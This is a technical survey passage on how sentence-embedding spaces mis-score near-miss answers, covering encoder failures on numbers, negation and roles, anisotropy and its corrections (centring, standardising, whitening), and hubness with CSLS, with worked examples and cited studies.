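Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested how encoders handle numbers more directly by comparing quantities such as "2 meters" and "7 meters". An encoder earned a point when the closer quantity had the higher cosine. The average across 24 encoders was 68%, the best was 75%, and newer models were not clearly better. Cosines followed the look of the numbers more than their size, and two widely used encoders placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. Weighting the dimensions to fit the task helped only a little, which suggests that a different threshold or rescaling will not fix the problem. Scores on unit conversions were also uneven, so an encoder may reject "0.5–1.4 m" when the reference is "50–140 cm". Comparing numbers and units with ordinary code is safer.

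Reversed roles cause errors because the two sentences contain the same words. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that has the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and with a reversal ("The author saved the lawyer"). In four language models without contrastive training, similarity followed the grammar, whereas people's ratings followed who did what. Contrastive training helps but does not remove the problem. Encoders got about a fifth of the role-swap cases in *Sentence Smith* wrong, and the two large encoders that Rizwan and colleagues tested still did much worse on relations and attributes, such as "inside" and "outside" a building, than on names.

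### Retraining and its costs

Training on well-chosen hard negatives can correct a specific kind of error. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) used examples written by a language model to improve an encoder's results on negation, and its performance on general tests stayed about the same. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested more than 25 encoders on statements that agree with or contradict a formal set of definitions. The best encoder was right on 73.9% of examples, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large was right on 38.8%. Contrastive training brought large gains.

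Other attempts clearly made encoders worse at some tasks. Adeola's retraining raised the share of correct choices from 0.42% to 29.37%, so the encoder still chose the false copy in most comparisons. It also became worse at tasks where one text contains only part of the other's information. Accuracy at classifying entailment, neutral pairs and contradictions from its vectors fell from 71% to 53%. Deng trained three encoders to recognise paraphrases with closely matched wording. They reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.93, but did worse on duplicate questions and agreed less with general similarity ratings. Anyone who retrains an encoder should therefore retest every relation, including those that already worked.

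### Encoders that take instructions

Some encoders accept an instruction before the text, such as "Represent this answer so that names of the same city are close". Attention lets the instruction influence every later token, so the same answer can have different vectors for different purposes. Such an encoder seems well suited to a grader that must accept "Sydney" when checking whether an answer names a city but reject it when marking a quiz.

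There is little direct evidence that instructions can control similarity this precisely. In Opitz and Michail's test of quantities, the instruction-following version of the encoder multilingual E5 large ordered 75% of the pairs correctly, compared with 70% for the ordinary version, but the two also differ in training. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six models on 11 standard datasets with about 40 suitable instructions for each. The standard deviation of the scores was typically 2% to 6% of the average, but reached 30% to 45% for some combinations of model and task. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best instructions and the others kept their defaults.

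None of those datasets involved grading answers against a reference, but the results suggest that changing the instruction can matter as much as changing the encoder. A builder should try several wordings and test the chosen one on answers that weren't used to choose it.

### Models that read both texts together

A cross-encoder takes the candidate and the reference as a single input and returns a score. Attention can then compare the words of the two answers directly. Neither answer has a vector of its own, so the method has no representation space in the sense used for the other graders.

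Three cross-encoders from the BGE family had AUCs of 0.89 to 0.94 on Deng's pairs with matched wording, where separate encoders reached at most 0.70. Other cross-encoders did no better than separate encoders, with one from Jina scoring 0.64 and two trained on search data scoring about 0.55. The last two learned to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, so the choice of training pairs matters here too.

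Deng also tested whether the gain comes from processing the two sentences together. A simple classifier given a language model's separate vectors for each sentence stayed near chance. When the same model processed both sentences at once, a classifier using its internal state typically reached 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one brought the result back to chance, so the classifier was using the relation between the sentences.

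Cross-encoders are slow for comparing every pair in a large collection, but grading rarely requires that. With one reference per question, a cross-encoder runs once per candidate, as does a model that encodes each text separately, once it has stored the reference vector. The cross-encoder's input is longer because it includes the reference, but this adds only modest computation for short answers.

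Results may still not carry over to new material. Frias tested a cross-encoder trained on entailment that scored 0.831 on one set of altered instructions and 0.533 on a set written separately. The second set was small, and the plausible range for its score is 0.36 to 0.71.

### The Canberra candidates

None of these studies tested bare city names, so these predictions are partly inference. "Canberra, ACT" should score higher than it did with static vectors, because the city's name helps distinguish the abbreviation from the verb "act". "Australian Capital Territory" and "Parliament House" will probably score well with encoders trained for search.

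"Sydney" and "Canberra" share no words, which helps the encoder tell them apart, though both are Australian cities. Putting each answer in a sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", adds five shared words and would probably raise the wrong answer's score. A builder who needs the question for context should test both the bare answers and the full sentences.

"Not Canberra" is perhaps the near-miss most likely to be wrongly accepted. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports a similar case, in which the negation of a reference answer had the second-highest score against the reference, behind only the model's own conclusion. The encoder can always produce a vector for "Canbera" because it can split unfamiliar words into pieces, but those pieces may differ from the pieces of "Canberra". Capitalization can matter too.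 *When Claims Evolve* reports that changing it reduced accuracy for encoders that treat "Apple" and "apple" as different tokens.

The table compares the three kinds of space on these and other near-misses. "Measured" means a study tested the relation or reported an example of it. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the training objective, the scoring formula or the way the system processes text.

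| Near-miss | Knowledge-graph embeddings | Static word vectors | Sentence encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias or rewording | Full score if both names link to one entity (inferred) | Correlation of only 0.37–0.46 with similarity ratings (measured) | Can score below a near-copy with a false fact (measured) |
| Broader term | In TransE, cosine falls with each step up from "potato" (measured) | Close if the terms share contexts (inferred) | Fooled in 8.69% of cases, all contradictions (measured) |
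| Same type, wrong | TransE's top answers are mostly the right type but wrong (measured) | Ho Chi Minh City ranks just behind Hanoi (measured, one example) | Two large encoders almost always separated names in short statements (measured) |
| Associate | RDF2vec places the USA near Washington, D.C. (measured, one example) | Close; correlation of 0.60–0.75 with relatedness ratings (measured) | Close after training on search data (inferred) |
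| Antonym | Close if the terms share facts (inferred) | Close, because the contexts match (inferred) | Fooled in 30.96% of cases (measured) |
| Negation | Full score if the linker ignores "not" (inferred) | Cosine usually above 0.7 for one word plus "not" (inferred) | Fooled in 29.17% of cases (measured) |
| Changed number | Often no vector for the number (inferred) | Close for neighbouring years (inferred) | Correct answer closer in 54% of cases (measured) |
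| Reversed roles | Same score in DistMult (inferred) | Same vector if the words are the same (inferred) | Fooled in 20.84% of cases (measured) |
| Misspelling | Depends on the linker (inferred) | Often no vector, except in FastText (inferred) | Always has a vector, but the score is hard to predict (inferred) |

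## Measuring and correcting anisotropy

Many of a sentence encoder's errors come from its training pairs, but the shape of the space can also cause errors. Anisotropy, the uneven spread of vectors in a space, covers two problems. The vectors may all lean in one direction, which raises every cosine and makes fixed thresholds unreliable. They may also differ from one another mostly along a few directions, which can make a worse match score higher than a better one. The two problems often occur together, but they need different measurements and corrections.

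### A shared offset

Suppose an encoder gives each text a two-number vector of length one that captures its meaning. Now add a third coordinate of 3 to every vector. For two texts with original vectors u and v, the dot product becomes u·v + 9 and each length becomes √(1 + 9) = √10, so the cosine becomes

(u·v + 9) / 10

Cosines that ran from −1 to 1 now run from 0.8 to 1. Two texts whose vectors were at right angles now score 0.9 instead of 0, and a grader with a threshold of 0.8 passes everything. The scores keep their order, though, so moving the threshold restores the old verdicts. A threshold of 0.5 in the original space corresponds to 0.95 in the new one.

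The random-pair baseline, the average cosine of unrelated texts, shows how large the offset is. If the original vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the offset in this example raises the baseline from 0 to 0.9. Given the baseline b, a builder can rescale a score s as (s − b)/(1 − b). A score of 0.98 then becomes 0.08/0.1 = 0.8, which is the original cosine. In a real space the rescaling is only approximate, because texts do not all share exactly the same offset.

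### A dominant coordinate that varies

Suppose the third coordinate instead varies with something unrelated to meaning, such as punctuation, and the reference answer is (1, 0, 3). The answer (1, 0, 1) has the same meaning as the reference, since their first two coordinates match, and their cosine is (1 + 3)/(√10 × √2) = 0.894. The answer (0, 1, 3) has a different meaning, but its cosine with the reference is higher, at 9/10 = 0.900. Any threshold that accepts the right answer therefore also accepts the wrong one.

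Subtracting the average vector removes the offset but does not correct the ranking of the pairs. If the average is (0, 0, 2), the three vectors become (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 1). The pair with the same meaning now has a cosine of 0, which is still lower than the 0.5 for the pair with different meanings.

The random-pair baseline can also miss the problem completely. If half the vectors in a collection are (1, 0) and the other half are (−1, 0), the average cosine is about 0, although all the variation lies along one line. A builder therefore also needs to measure the share of the total variance that comes from the dimension with the highest variance. A dimension is one position in the vector, and its variance is the average squared distance of its values from their mean.

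### Rogue dimensions

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the random-pair baseline in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, randomly chosen words in different contexts had an average cosine of about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last. If the baseline is 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95, though high, are less alike than the average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's baseline from that layer's scores.

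Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for the source of these high averages. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, and they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of XLNet, another early language model, a single dimension accounted for at least 99% of the average cosine. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for 97%. Timkey and van Schijndel call these dominant dimensions "rogue dimensions". In word2vec and GloVe, no dimension accounted for more than about 10%.

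Timkey and van Schijndel also separated the two problems. A dimension with a large constant value raises the average cosine without changing how pairs rank, whereas a dimension with a large variance can determine the ranking. To test for the second effect, they deleted the dimension that contributed most and compared the new cosines with the old ones. The new cosines explained 2.8% of the variation in the old ones in XLNet's last layer, 4.6% in BERT's second-to-last layer, and 99.8% in word2vec.

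These results matter more because the rogue dimensions don't seem to carry most of the meaning. When the researchers set them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the models' predictions barely changed. The dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, and other researchers have linked them to word frequency. In most of GPT-2's layers, two tokens that each began a text had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. This is a risk for BERTScore because it matches texts token by token, though the size of the risk depends on the model and the layer.

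### The two measurements in sentence encoders

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports both measurements for sentence vectors. The table lists seven of the nineteen encoders.

| Encoder | Training | Random-pair baseline | Variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | language model | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | language model | 0.572 | 15.0% |
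| E5-Mistral-7B | contrastive | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| Multilingual BERT | language model | 0.445 | 0.5% |
| BGE-large | contrastive | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| E5-large | contrastive | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | contrastive | 0.016 | 0.3% |

E5-large has a higher baseline than Qwen2.5-7B, but its largest dimension holds only 0.2% of the variance, compared with 15% for Qwen2.5-7B. So E5-large's problem is mainly its high baseline, while Qwen2.5-7B has both a high baseline and a dominant dimension. A threshold of 0.6 would be far above the average score for unrelated pairs with all-mpnet-base, but below it with E5-large.

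A high baseline similarity is poor evidence that a space ranks texts badly. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, found a median cosine of 0.833 between papers and called this fatal for finding nearest neighbours. After the study subtracted the mean, removed one direction and rescaled each dimension, the median fell to −0.010. Subtracting the mean alone would probably have brought it close to zero. The lower median also does not show that the neighbours improved.

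### Whether transformers have to be anisotropic

Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy might be inherent to producing vectors that depend on context. A common alternative explanation is that training causes anisotropy by repeatedly pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in the same direction.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare tokens explain anisotropy by examining models that read characters or bytes, which should largely avoid the problem. All of these models were still clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Transformers trained on speech had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Even an untrained transformer layer gave its outputs a slightly higher average cosine similarity than its inputs. As a BERT model trained, its queries and keys drifted along shared directions,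 which let attention concentrate on particular tokens. They conclude that the attention mechanism itself produces anisotropy.

Some transformers spread their vectors evenly. Godey and colleagues found this in MiT, an image transformer. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) found it in the large Pythia language models, and reports that their final normalisation step had adapted to even out the vectors. The smaller Pythia-410M has a baseline of 0.580 in Parupudi's data, so models of similar design can differ considerably.

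Training choices also affect anisotropy. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces some of the anisotropy in word vectors to Adam, a widely used algorithm for updating a network's weights, and reduces it by modifying Adam. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger training batches make a model's vectors spread across more directions, while weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) makes them spread across fewer. Neither change had a consistent effect on performance. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues propose that training amplifies a few directions in particular. In the models they tested, directions extracted from the internal states received an unusually large share of the training signal.

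This evidence suggests that attention encourages anisotropy but does not make it inevitable. A builder cannot infer a model's geometry from its architecture, and recent models vary widely. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six and found that GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

Researchers also disagree about the local structure of these spaces. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* argues that the vectors form separate clusters and are evenly spread within them. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) notes that, if so, the models may already use their space well, so a correction would have less to improve.

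Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, found this only partly true. They divided token vectors into 20 clusters, subtracted each cluster's mean and applied an isotropy measure that equals 1 for a perfectly even space. The score for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, rose from almost 0 to 0.603 and BERT's rose to 0.262, but GPT-2's stayed at almost exactly 0. They suggest that earlier work reached a different conclusion because it relied on average cosines. GPT-2's centred vectors lie along a line, so positive and negative cosines cancel, as they do for (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

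Strict isotropy would not be a sensible goal for a grader, which needs equivalent answers to lie close together. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) shows that a strictly isotropic space cannot contain clusters.

### When another measure does better than cosine

Parupudi tested whether a dominant dimension makes cosine a poor choice. The study compared nineteen similarity measures, none of which needs fitting, on nineteen encoders with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. It used seven datasets of sentence pairs. Three have graded similarity ratings, two are labeled for whether the sentences are paraphrases or duplicates, and two are labeled for whether one sentence entails the other. For every combination of measure, encoder and dataset, the study calculated the rank correlation between the similarity scores and the labels.

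An encoder counted as crowded if its largest dimension held more than 1% of the variance. Nine were crowded and ten were well spread.

| Average result | Crowded encoders | Well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine's correlation with the labels | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the best alternative measure | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Gain from comparing the rank order of entries | 0.053 | 0.000 |
| Gain from Manhattan distance | 0.028 | −0.001 |
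| Gain from the dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |
| Change in cosine's correlation after removing ten leading directions | +0.093 | −0.014 |

Parupudi picked the best alternative separately for each encoder and dataset, so part of the 0.055 gain is luck. That part must be small, because a single measure gained 0.053 by itself. That measure replaces each entry of a vector with its rank within the vector, which stops one huge value from outweighing the rest. Manhattan distance also limits the effect of a large value, because it adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. The gains are only in how the scores are ordered, since differences in calibration nearly vanished once Parupudi fitted the scores to labels.

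The largest dimension's share of the variance predicted how much an encoder would gain, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case. The random-pair baseline predicted the gain less well, with a linear correlation of 0.69. This fits the worked examples, in which a high baseline alone does not change the order.

Size and training explained the gains less well than crowding did. Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral gained only 0.004, though both have about 7 billion parameters. E5-Mistral's embeddings are crowded despite its contrastive training, and other measures improved its results. Multilingual BERT had no such training, but its embeddings are well spread and it did not benefit.

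To test the cause more directly, Parupudi removed the directions along which the vectors varied most. On the crowded encoders, removing one direction cut the best alternative's advantage by 38%, removing five cut it by 76%, and removing ten cut it by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut it by only 10%. The damage therefore comes from something in the highest-variance directions, though perhaps not from the variance alone, because removing a direction also removes whatever information it holds.

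The study has other limits. Only one encoder had well-spread embeddings and still performed poorly with cosine similarity, so it is hard to fully separate the effects of crowding from those of a generally weak encoder. The texts were short and mostly English, and none of the datasets compares an answer with a reference. The 1% cut-off is best treated as a rough guide, since BERT (1.5%) and multilingual BERT (0.5%) fall on different sides of it.

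The first row of the table may be the most useful to a builder. Even with the best alternative measure, the crowded encoders averaged only about 0.38, far below the 0.602 that the well-spread ones reached with plain cosine. So switching to a better encoder should help much more than switching measures. The alternative measures are mainly useful when the builder has to work with a language model's internal states.

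### Measuring a space

Both measurements need only unlabelled texts and simple arithmetic:

1. Collect at least a few thousand texts like those the grader will compare, and encode them with the same model, pooling and instruction. Keep them separate from the labelled test set. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) used 2,000 vectors for its baselines.
2. Calculate the random-pair baseline. For vectors of length one, the average dot product over all pairs is about ‖μ‖², where μ is the mean vector, so there is no need to compare every pair. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, report a mean vector of length 0.85 for an instruction-following version of E5-large, which implies a baseline of about 0.72. For MiniLM, the length is 0.19 and the baseline about 0.04.
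3. Calculate the variance of each dimension, then divide the largest by the total.
4. Find the direction along which the vectors vary most, using principal component analysis, and calculate its share of the variance too. This catches variation that runs across many dimensions. For example, a line that runs equally through 100 dimensions could hold all the variance while giving each dimension a share of only 1%.
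5. Read the texts that lie furthest along that direction at each end. If they differ mainly in length or punctuation, removing the direction is probably safe. If they differ in subject, it holds information the grader may need.

If the baseline is high but no dimension or direction dominates, the builder can keep the vectors and set a threshold for that encoder. If one dominates, a different encoder is the first thing to try, followed by one of the corrections below. A space with a low baseline and no dominant direction needs no correction.

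### Corrections and what they cost

The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts the mean vector from every vector. It removes a shared offset but can leave the order wrong, as the second worked example showed. Similarly, when Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of word pairs, centring helped most models but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very large variances.

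Ren and colleagues recommend a variant that removes each vector's component along the mean direction. If m is the mean vector rescaled to length one, the corrected vector is

e − (e·m)m

In the second worked example, m is (0, 0, 1), so this deletes the third coordinate and puts the pairs in the right order. This works because the mean direction and the dominant direction happen to be the same. In the five encoders the study examined, the cosine between the two directions was only between 0.03 and 0.51.

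The variant clearly improved classification for 29 of 38 encoders and clearly harmed it for none. It improved search results for 22 and worsened them for 4, but most of the total gain came from one family of models. The researchers had also deliberately added encoders with long mean vectors, which benefit most. The gains were small. Among five encoders tested in more detail, the change in average benchmark score ranged from −0.05 percentage points for MiniLM to +0.69.

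Standardising also begins by subtracting the mean, then divides each dimension by its standard deviation (the square root of its variance). Suppose the three standard deviations in the second example are 1, 1 and 2. The vectors become (1, 0, 0.5), (1, 0, −0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). The pair with the same meaning now correctly ranks higher, scoring 0.6 to the other pair's 0.2. Of the methods that Timkey and van Schijndel compared, standardising gave the most consistent improvement.

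All-but-the-top, which Mu and Viswanath developed for static word vectors, subtracts the mean and removes however many leading directions the builder chooses. Mu and Viswanath suggested removing one for every 100 dimensions, but when Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human ratings poorly. RoBERTa did better when they removed only one, and no number helped GPT-2 significantly.

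Rajaee and Pilehvar removed directions separately within each cluster of token vectors. BERT's correlation with a standard set of similarity ratings rose from 0.474 to 0.655 after a single correction for the whole space, and to 0.660 after the clustered version. For GPT-2 the figures were 0.248, 0.557 and 0.623. Some of the removed directions encoded grammatical information. Before the correction, BERT placed two uses of a verb closer together when they shared a tense but not a meaning than when they shared a meaning but not a tense. Afterwards, the uses that shared a meaning were slightly closer. This might help a grader that ignores tense, but it could hurt one that has to tell "is retiring" from "retired".

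Whitening goes furthest. It subtracts the mean, rotates the vectors so that their main directions of variation line up with the axes, and divides each axis by its standard deviation:

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

The columns of U are the main directions and Λ holds their variances. A version of whitening called ZCA then rotates the result back, which does not change any cosines. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ZCA whitening reduced the baselines of all seven models to between 0.001 and 0.040. GPT-2's baseline had been 0.997.

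A whitened space can have a low baseline and still grade near-misses badly. Whitening multiplies a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100, so that it counts as much as any other, even if it is mostly noise. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) reports that whitening raised BERT's average correlation on seven similarity tasks from 0.630 to 0.678, but lowered the result on one of them. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) also reports gains for BERT and LLaMA on similarity tasks, but mostly losses for encoders that had already received similarity training. In classification, average accuracy fell for all eight models, by 2.5 to 15.2 points, though those tests trained a classifier on the vectors, which a nearness grader does not do. Ren and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that whitening lowered each of five encoders' average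 scores, by 0.64 to 5.18 points.

Comparing rank order does not require a sample of texts. In the second example, the ranks of the entries are (2, 1, 3) for the first vector, (2.5, 1, 2.5) for the one with the same meaning and (1, 2, 3) for the one with a different meaning. Their correlations with the first vector are 0.87 and 0.5, so the vector with the same meaning correctly scores higher. Timkey and van Schijndel found that using ranks improved results at every layer of every model they tested, though often by less than standardising did. A dominant direction might also explain why LLaMA3-70B did better with rank correlation than with cosine in the study by Xu and colleagues, but they did not test this.

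The last column of this table shows how much a correction hurts performance where none is needed. MiniLM is well spread, with a low baseline. The MiniLM figures are changes in its average benchmark score. The other figures are average changes in correlation across Parupudi's ten well-spread encoders.

| Correction | Shared offset | Dominant varying direction | Effect on well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
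| Centring | removes it | leaves it | +0.03 points (MiniLM) |
| Removing the mean direction | removes it | removes it only if the two directions match | −0.05 points (MiniLM) |
| Standardising | removes it | shrinks it if it follows one dimension | no figure |
| Removing ten leading directions | removes it, if centring comes first | removes it | −0.014 correlation |
| Whitening | removes it | shrinks it to the size of the others | −0.64 points (MiniLM) |
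| Comparing ranks | limits it if few dimensions carry it | limits it if few dimensions carry it | 0.000 correlation |

### Distinctions that a correction cannot restore

Spreading embeddings more evenly does not enable an encoder to make a distinction it never learned. PAWS, one of Parupudi's datasets, tests paraphrase recognition with sentence pairs made by scrambling words. The well-spread encoders had an average correlation of 0.236 with its labels, compared with 0.857 on a standard set of similarity ratings. None of the alternative measures improved the PAWS result.

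Each correction in the table applies the same formula to every text. If an encoder gives "Canberra" and "not Canberra" the same vector, the correction cannot separate them. If the two vectors differ slightly, the correction may enlarge or shrink the gap, depending on the gap's direction. A builder who applies any correction should therefore set a new threshold and retest every relation.

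## Hubs and frequent words

Anisotropy affects a whole space, but other errors mainly affect particular items. Hubs are near neighbours of many items they have little to do with, so a grader can wrongly match them to those items. Word frequency causes a different error. In BERT, two uses of a common word tend to get a lower cosine than two uses of a rare word, even when people judge the two uses in each pair to have the same meaning.

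### Counting neighbours

The k-occurrence of an item is the number of other items that have it among their k nearest neighbours. Every item has k nearest neighbours, so the average k-occurrence in a collection is k. A hub has a k-occurrence far above that average. An antihub has a k-occurrence of 0, so it is not among the k nearest neighbours of any other item.

The skewness of the k-occurrences measures how lopsided the counts are:

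skewness = average of ((N − mean) / standard deviation)³

Here N is the k-occurrence of one item. Suppose a program finds the single nearest neighbour of each of ten answers. If two answers appear twice as nearest neighbours, six appear once and two never appear, the counts are symmetric and the skewness is 0. If one answer appears six times, four appear once and five never appear, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is 1.73 and the skewness is 2.3. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, suggest that a skewness of 3 is already high.

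### Why points near the mean become hubs

Hubs appear in spaces with many dimensions because distances there become nearly equal. The squared distance between two vectors is a sum with one term per dimension. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, assumes that the m terms are independent, with average a and standard deviation s, and derives

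average distance ≈ √(m × a)

standard deviation of the distance ≈ s / (2√a)

The average distance grows with the number of dimensions, but the standard deviation does not. If every entry of both vectors comes from a standard bell curve, then a = 2 and s = 2.83. In 300 dimensions, the average distance is therefore about 24.5 and the standard deviation about 1. When Nielsen and colleagues drew 10,000 such distances, none was below 20. This shrinking of the spread relative to the average is called concentration of distances.

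Once all distances are nearly equal, a small advantage can decide which point is nearest. Points close to the mean have that advantage. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain it with Pythagoras' theorem. Two random vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles, so if the mean of the data is at the origin,

‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

For a given query y, the second term is the same for every x, so the nearest x tends to be the shortest, which is the one closest to the mean. In the 300-dimensional example, a typical point has a squared length of 300, so its squared distance from a typical query is about 600. A point with a squared length of 250 is at about 550, and it has this advantage with every query. The vectors are not exactly at right angles, so the central point will not always be nearest, but it will be nearest far more often than an average point. Deleting it would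 not help, because the next most central point would become a hub.

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but it can still produce hubs. Salvy and colleagues confirm that hubs disappear when points are spread evenly over a sphere, even in many dimensions. But the vectors from trained models are concentrated in some parts of the sphere, and items near those parts have more neighbours. For vectors of length one, an item's average cosine with the whole collection equals its dot product with the mean vector, so the items closest in direction to the mean have the highest average scores. Collecting more texts does not remove this effect, because it comes from how the vectors are distributed.

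The formulas overstate the problem for real encoders, whose dimensions are not independent. Lopez Fune used only artificial data, with 500 points at a time. According to earlier work that Salvy and colleagues cite, hubness depends on how many dimensions the data really vary in, which is usually fewer than the vectors have.

### Nearest neighbours and single pairs

The damage a hub does depends on the grading method. Suppose a grader has 200 reference answers and gives each candidate the label of the nearest one. If one reference is a hub, it will be the nearest for many candidates that should have matched other references. An antihub reference is never the nearest, so the grader never gives its label, even to a good paraphrase of it.

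When a grader scores one candidate against one reference, it doesn't compare the candidate with others. Being central can then only raise a candidate's score, which matters if the grader applies a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is a cosine of 0.70, and unrelated candidates average 0.40 with a reference, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the scores follow a bell curve, an unrelated candidate passes about 0.1% of the time. A central candidate that averages 0.60 with unrelated references, with the same standard deviation, passes about 16% of the time.

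High scores for unrelated pairs also occur in practice. *MINER* (2026), a paper on image search, cites a finding by Deguchi and colleagues that a single hub text can score highly against many unrelated images in models based on CLIP, which puts images and captions in one space. Generic replies may get high scores in the same way when similarity is used as a training reward.

### Benign and nuisance hubs in language models

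Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. They took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections, and counted an item as a hub if it appeared in at least 100 lists of 10 nearest neighbours.

Nielsen and colleagues first examined the comparison a model makes when it predicts the next token. The model takes the dot product of its vector for the text so far with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the results into probabilities. If p is a token's probability, 1 − p can serve as its distance from the text. They prove that these distances do not concentrate as dimensions are added unless the model's predictions approach equal probabilities for every token, which is far from the case for a model that has learned to predict text.

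Many hubs still appeared, with a skewness above 40 for every model and collection. They were mostly very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. With passages from Pile10k, a varied collection of text, one token was among the ten most likely continuations in 11,715 of Pythia's 50,000 predictions. The hubs depended on the text. Their k-occurrences had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the tokens' frequency in Pile10k, but only 0.25 with their frequency in a collection of books.

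These hubs are benign. When Pythia's top prediction for a Pile10k passage was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Hub predictions were more accurate for all five models on all three collections, so removing these hubs would remove many correct answers. The higher accuracy does not mean that being a hub makes a prediction better, since common words may simply be easier to predict.

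Nielsen and colleagues then compared passages with each other, using the model's internal state at the last token. Developers who use a language model as an encoder make the same kind of comparison. The table gives the results for Pile10k, with neighbours ranked by cosine in the last two columns.

| Model | Hubs in predictions | Highest k-occurrence | Hubs among passages | Highest k-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
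| Pythia | 540 | 11,715 | 156 | 455 |
| OLMo | 519 | 11,795 | 41 | 220 |
| OPT | 536 | 12,335 | 180 | 707 |
| Mistral | 527 | 12,376 | 201 | 596 |
| Llama | 501 | 15,174 | 34 | 164 |

The hubs among the passages are fewer and less extreme, but they are the harmful ones. Nielsen and colleagues call them nuisance hubs because they appeared as neighbors of passages with largely unrelated meanings. One of Pythia's hubs was a fragment of an arithmetic exercise. When the researchers compared the vocabulary's vectors with each other, the hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces and unused placeholder tokens, and their k-occurrences did not follow word frequency.

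Counting hubs is therefore not enough to decide whether to correct them. A builder should also read the ten or twenty items with the highest k-occurrences, along with some of the items whose neighbour lists they appear in. If the matches make sense, a correction could do harm. The counts in the table are not estimates for a typical grader, because the passages in this study began and ended at random points and none of the five models was a dedicated sentence encoder.

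### Measurements in other spaces

Salvy and colleagues measured hubs in 17 combinations of a dataset and an encoder, 16 with images and one with music. Using k = 5, they calculated the ratio of the k-occurrences of the top 1% of items to those of the average item. Without hubs, this ratio would be slightly above 2, and fewer than 1% of items would be antihubs. The measured ratios ranged from 4.4 to 16.6, and 9% to 31% of items were antihubs. The newer image encoder DINOv3 had higher ratios than its predecessor DINOv2 on all four image datasets, though its vectors have four times as many dimensions.

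For text, *HypRAG* (2026) reports a search test with 100,000 passages and 6,980 queries. An ordinary encoder with mean pooling had a skewness of 71.3 at k = 10, and 74.3% of the passages never appeared in any top ten. Many passages would be left out even without hubs. The queries have only 69,800 places between them, so at least 30% of the passages must be left out, and filling the places at random would leave out about 50%. Some passages may also be irrelevant to every query. The comparison between encoders is more useful, and it shows that pooling can affect hubs a great deal. An encoder that works in curved space left out 61.6% of the passages when its pooling gave extra weight to tokens far from the centre, and 97.45% when it used the vector of a special token.

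The same study gives an example of this failure. When a user asked about the guide to a television's voice assistant, the encoder GTE returned pages on picture quality and antenna connections. Given these pages, the language model correctly replied that they did not mention the guide. The example comes from researchers promoting a rival encoder, so it illustrates the error but does not show how common it is.

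### Correcting for hubs

The best-known correction for text is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*. It lowers the scores of items that are close to many others:

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

In a grader, x is a query and y is a possible match from another set. The term r(x) is the average cosine between x and its K nearest neighbours among the possible matches, and r(y) is the average cosine between y and its K nearest neighbours among the queries. Conneau and colleagues use K = 10 and report essentially the same results with 5 and 50.

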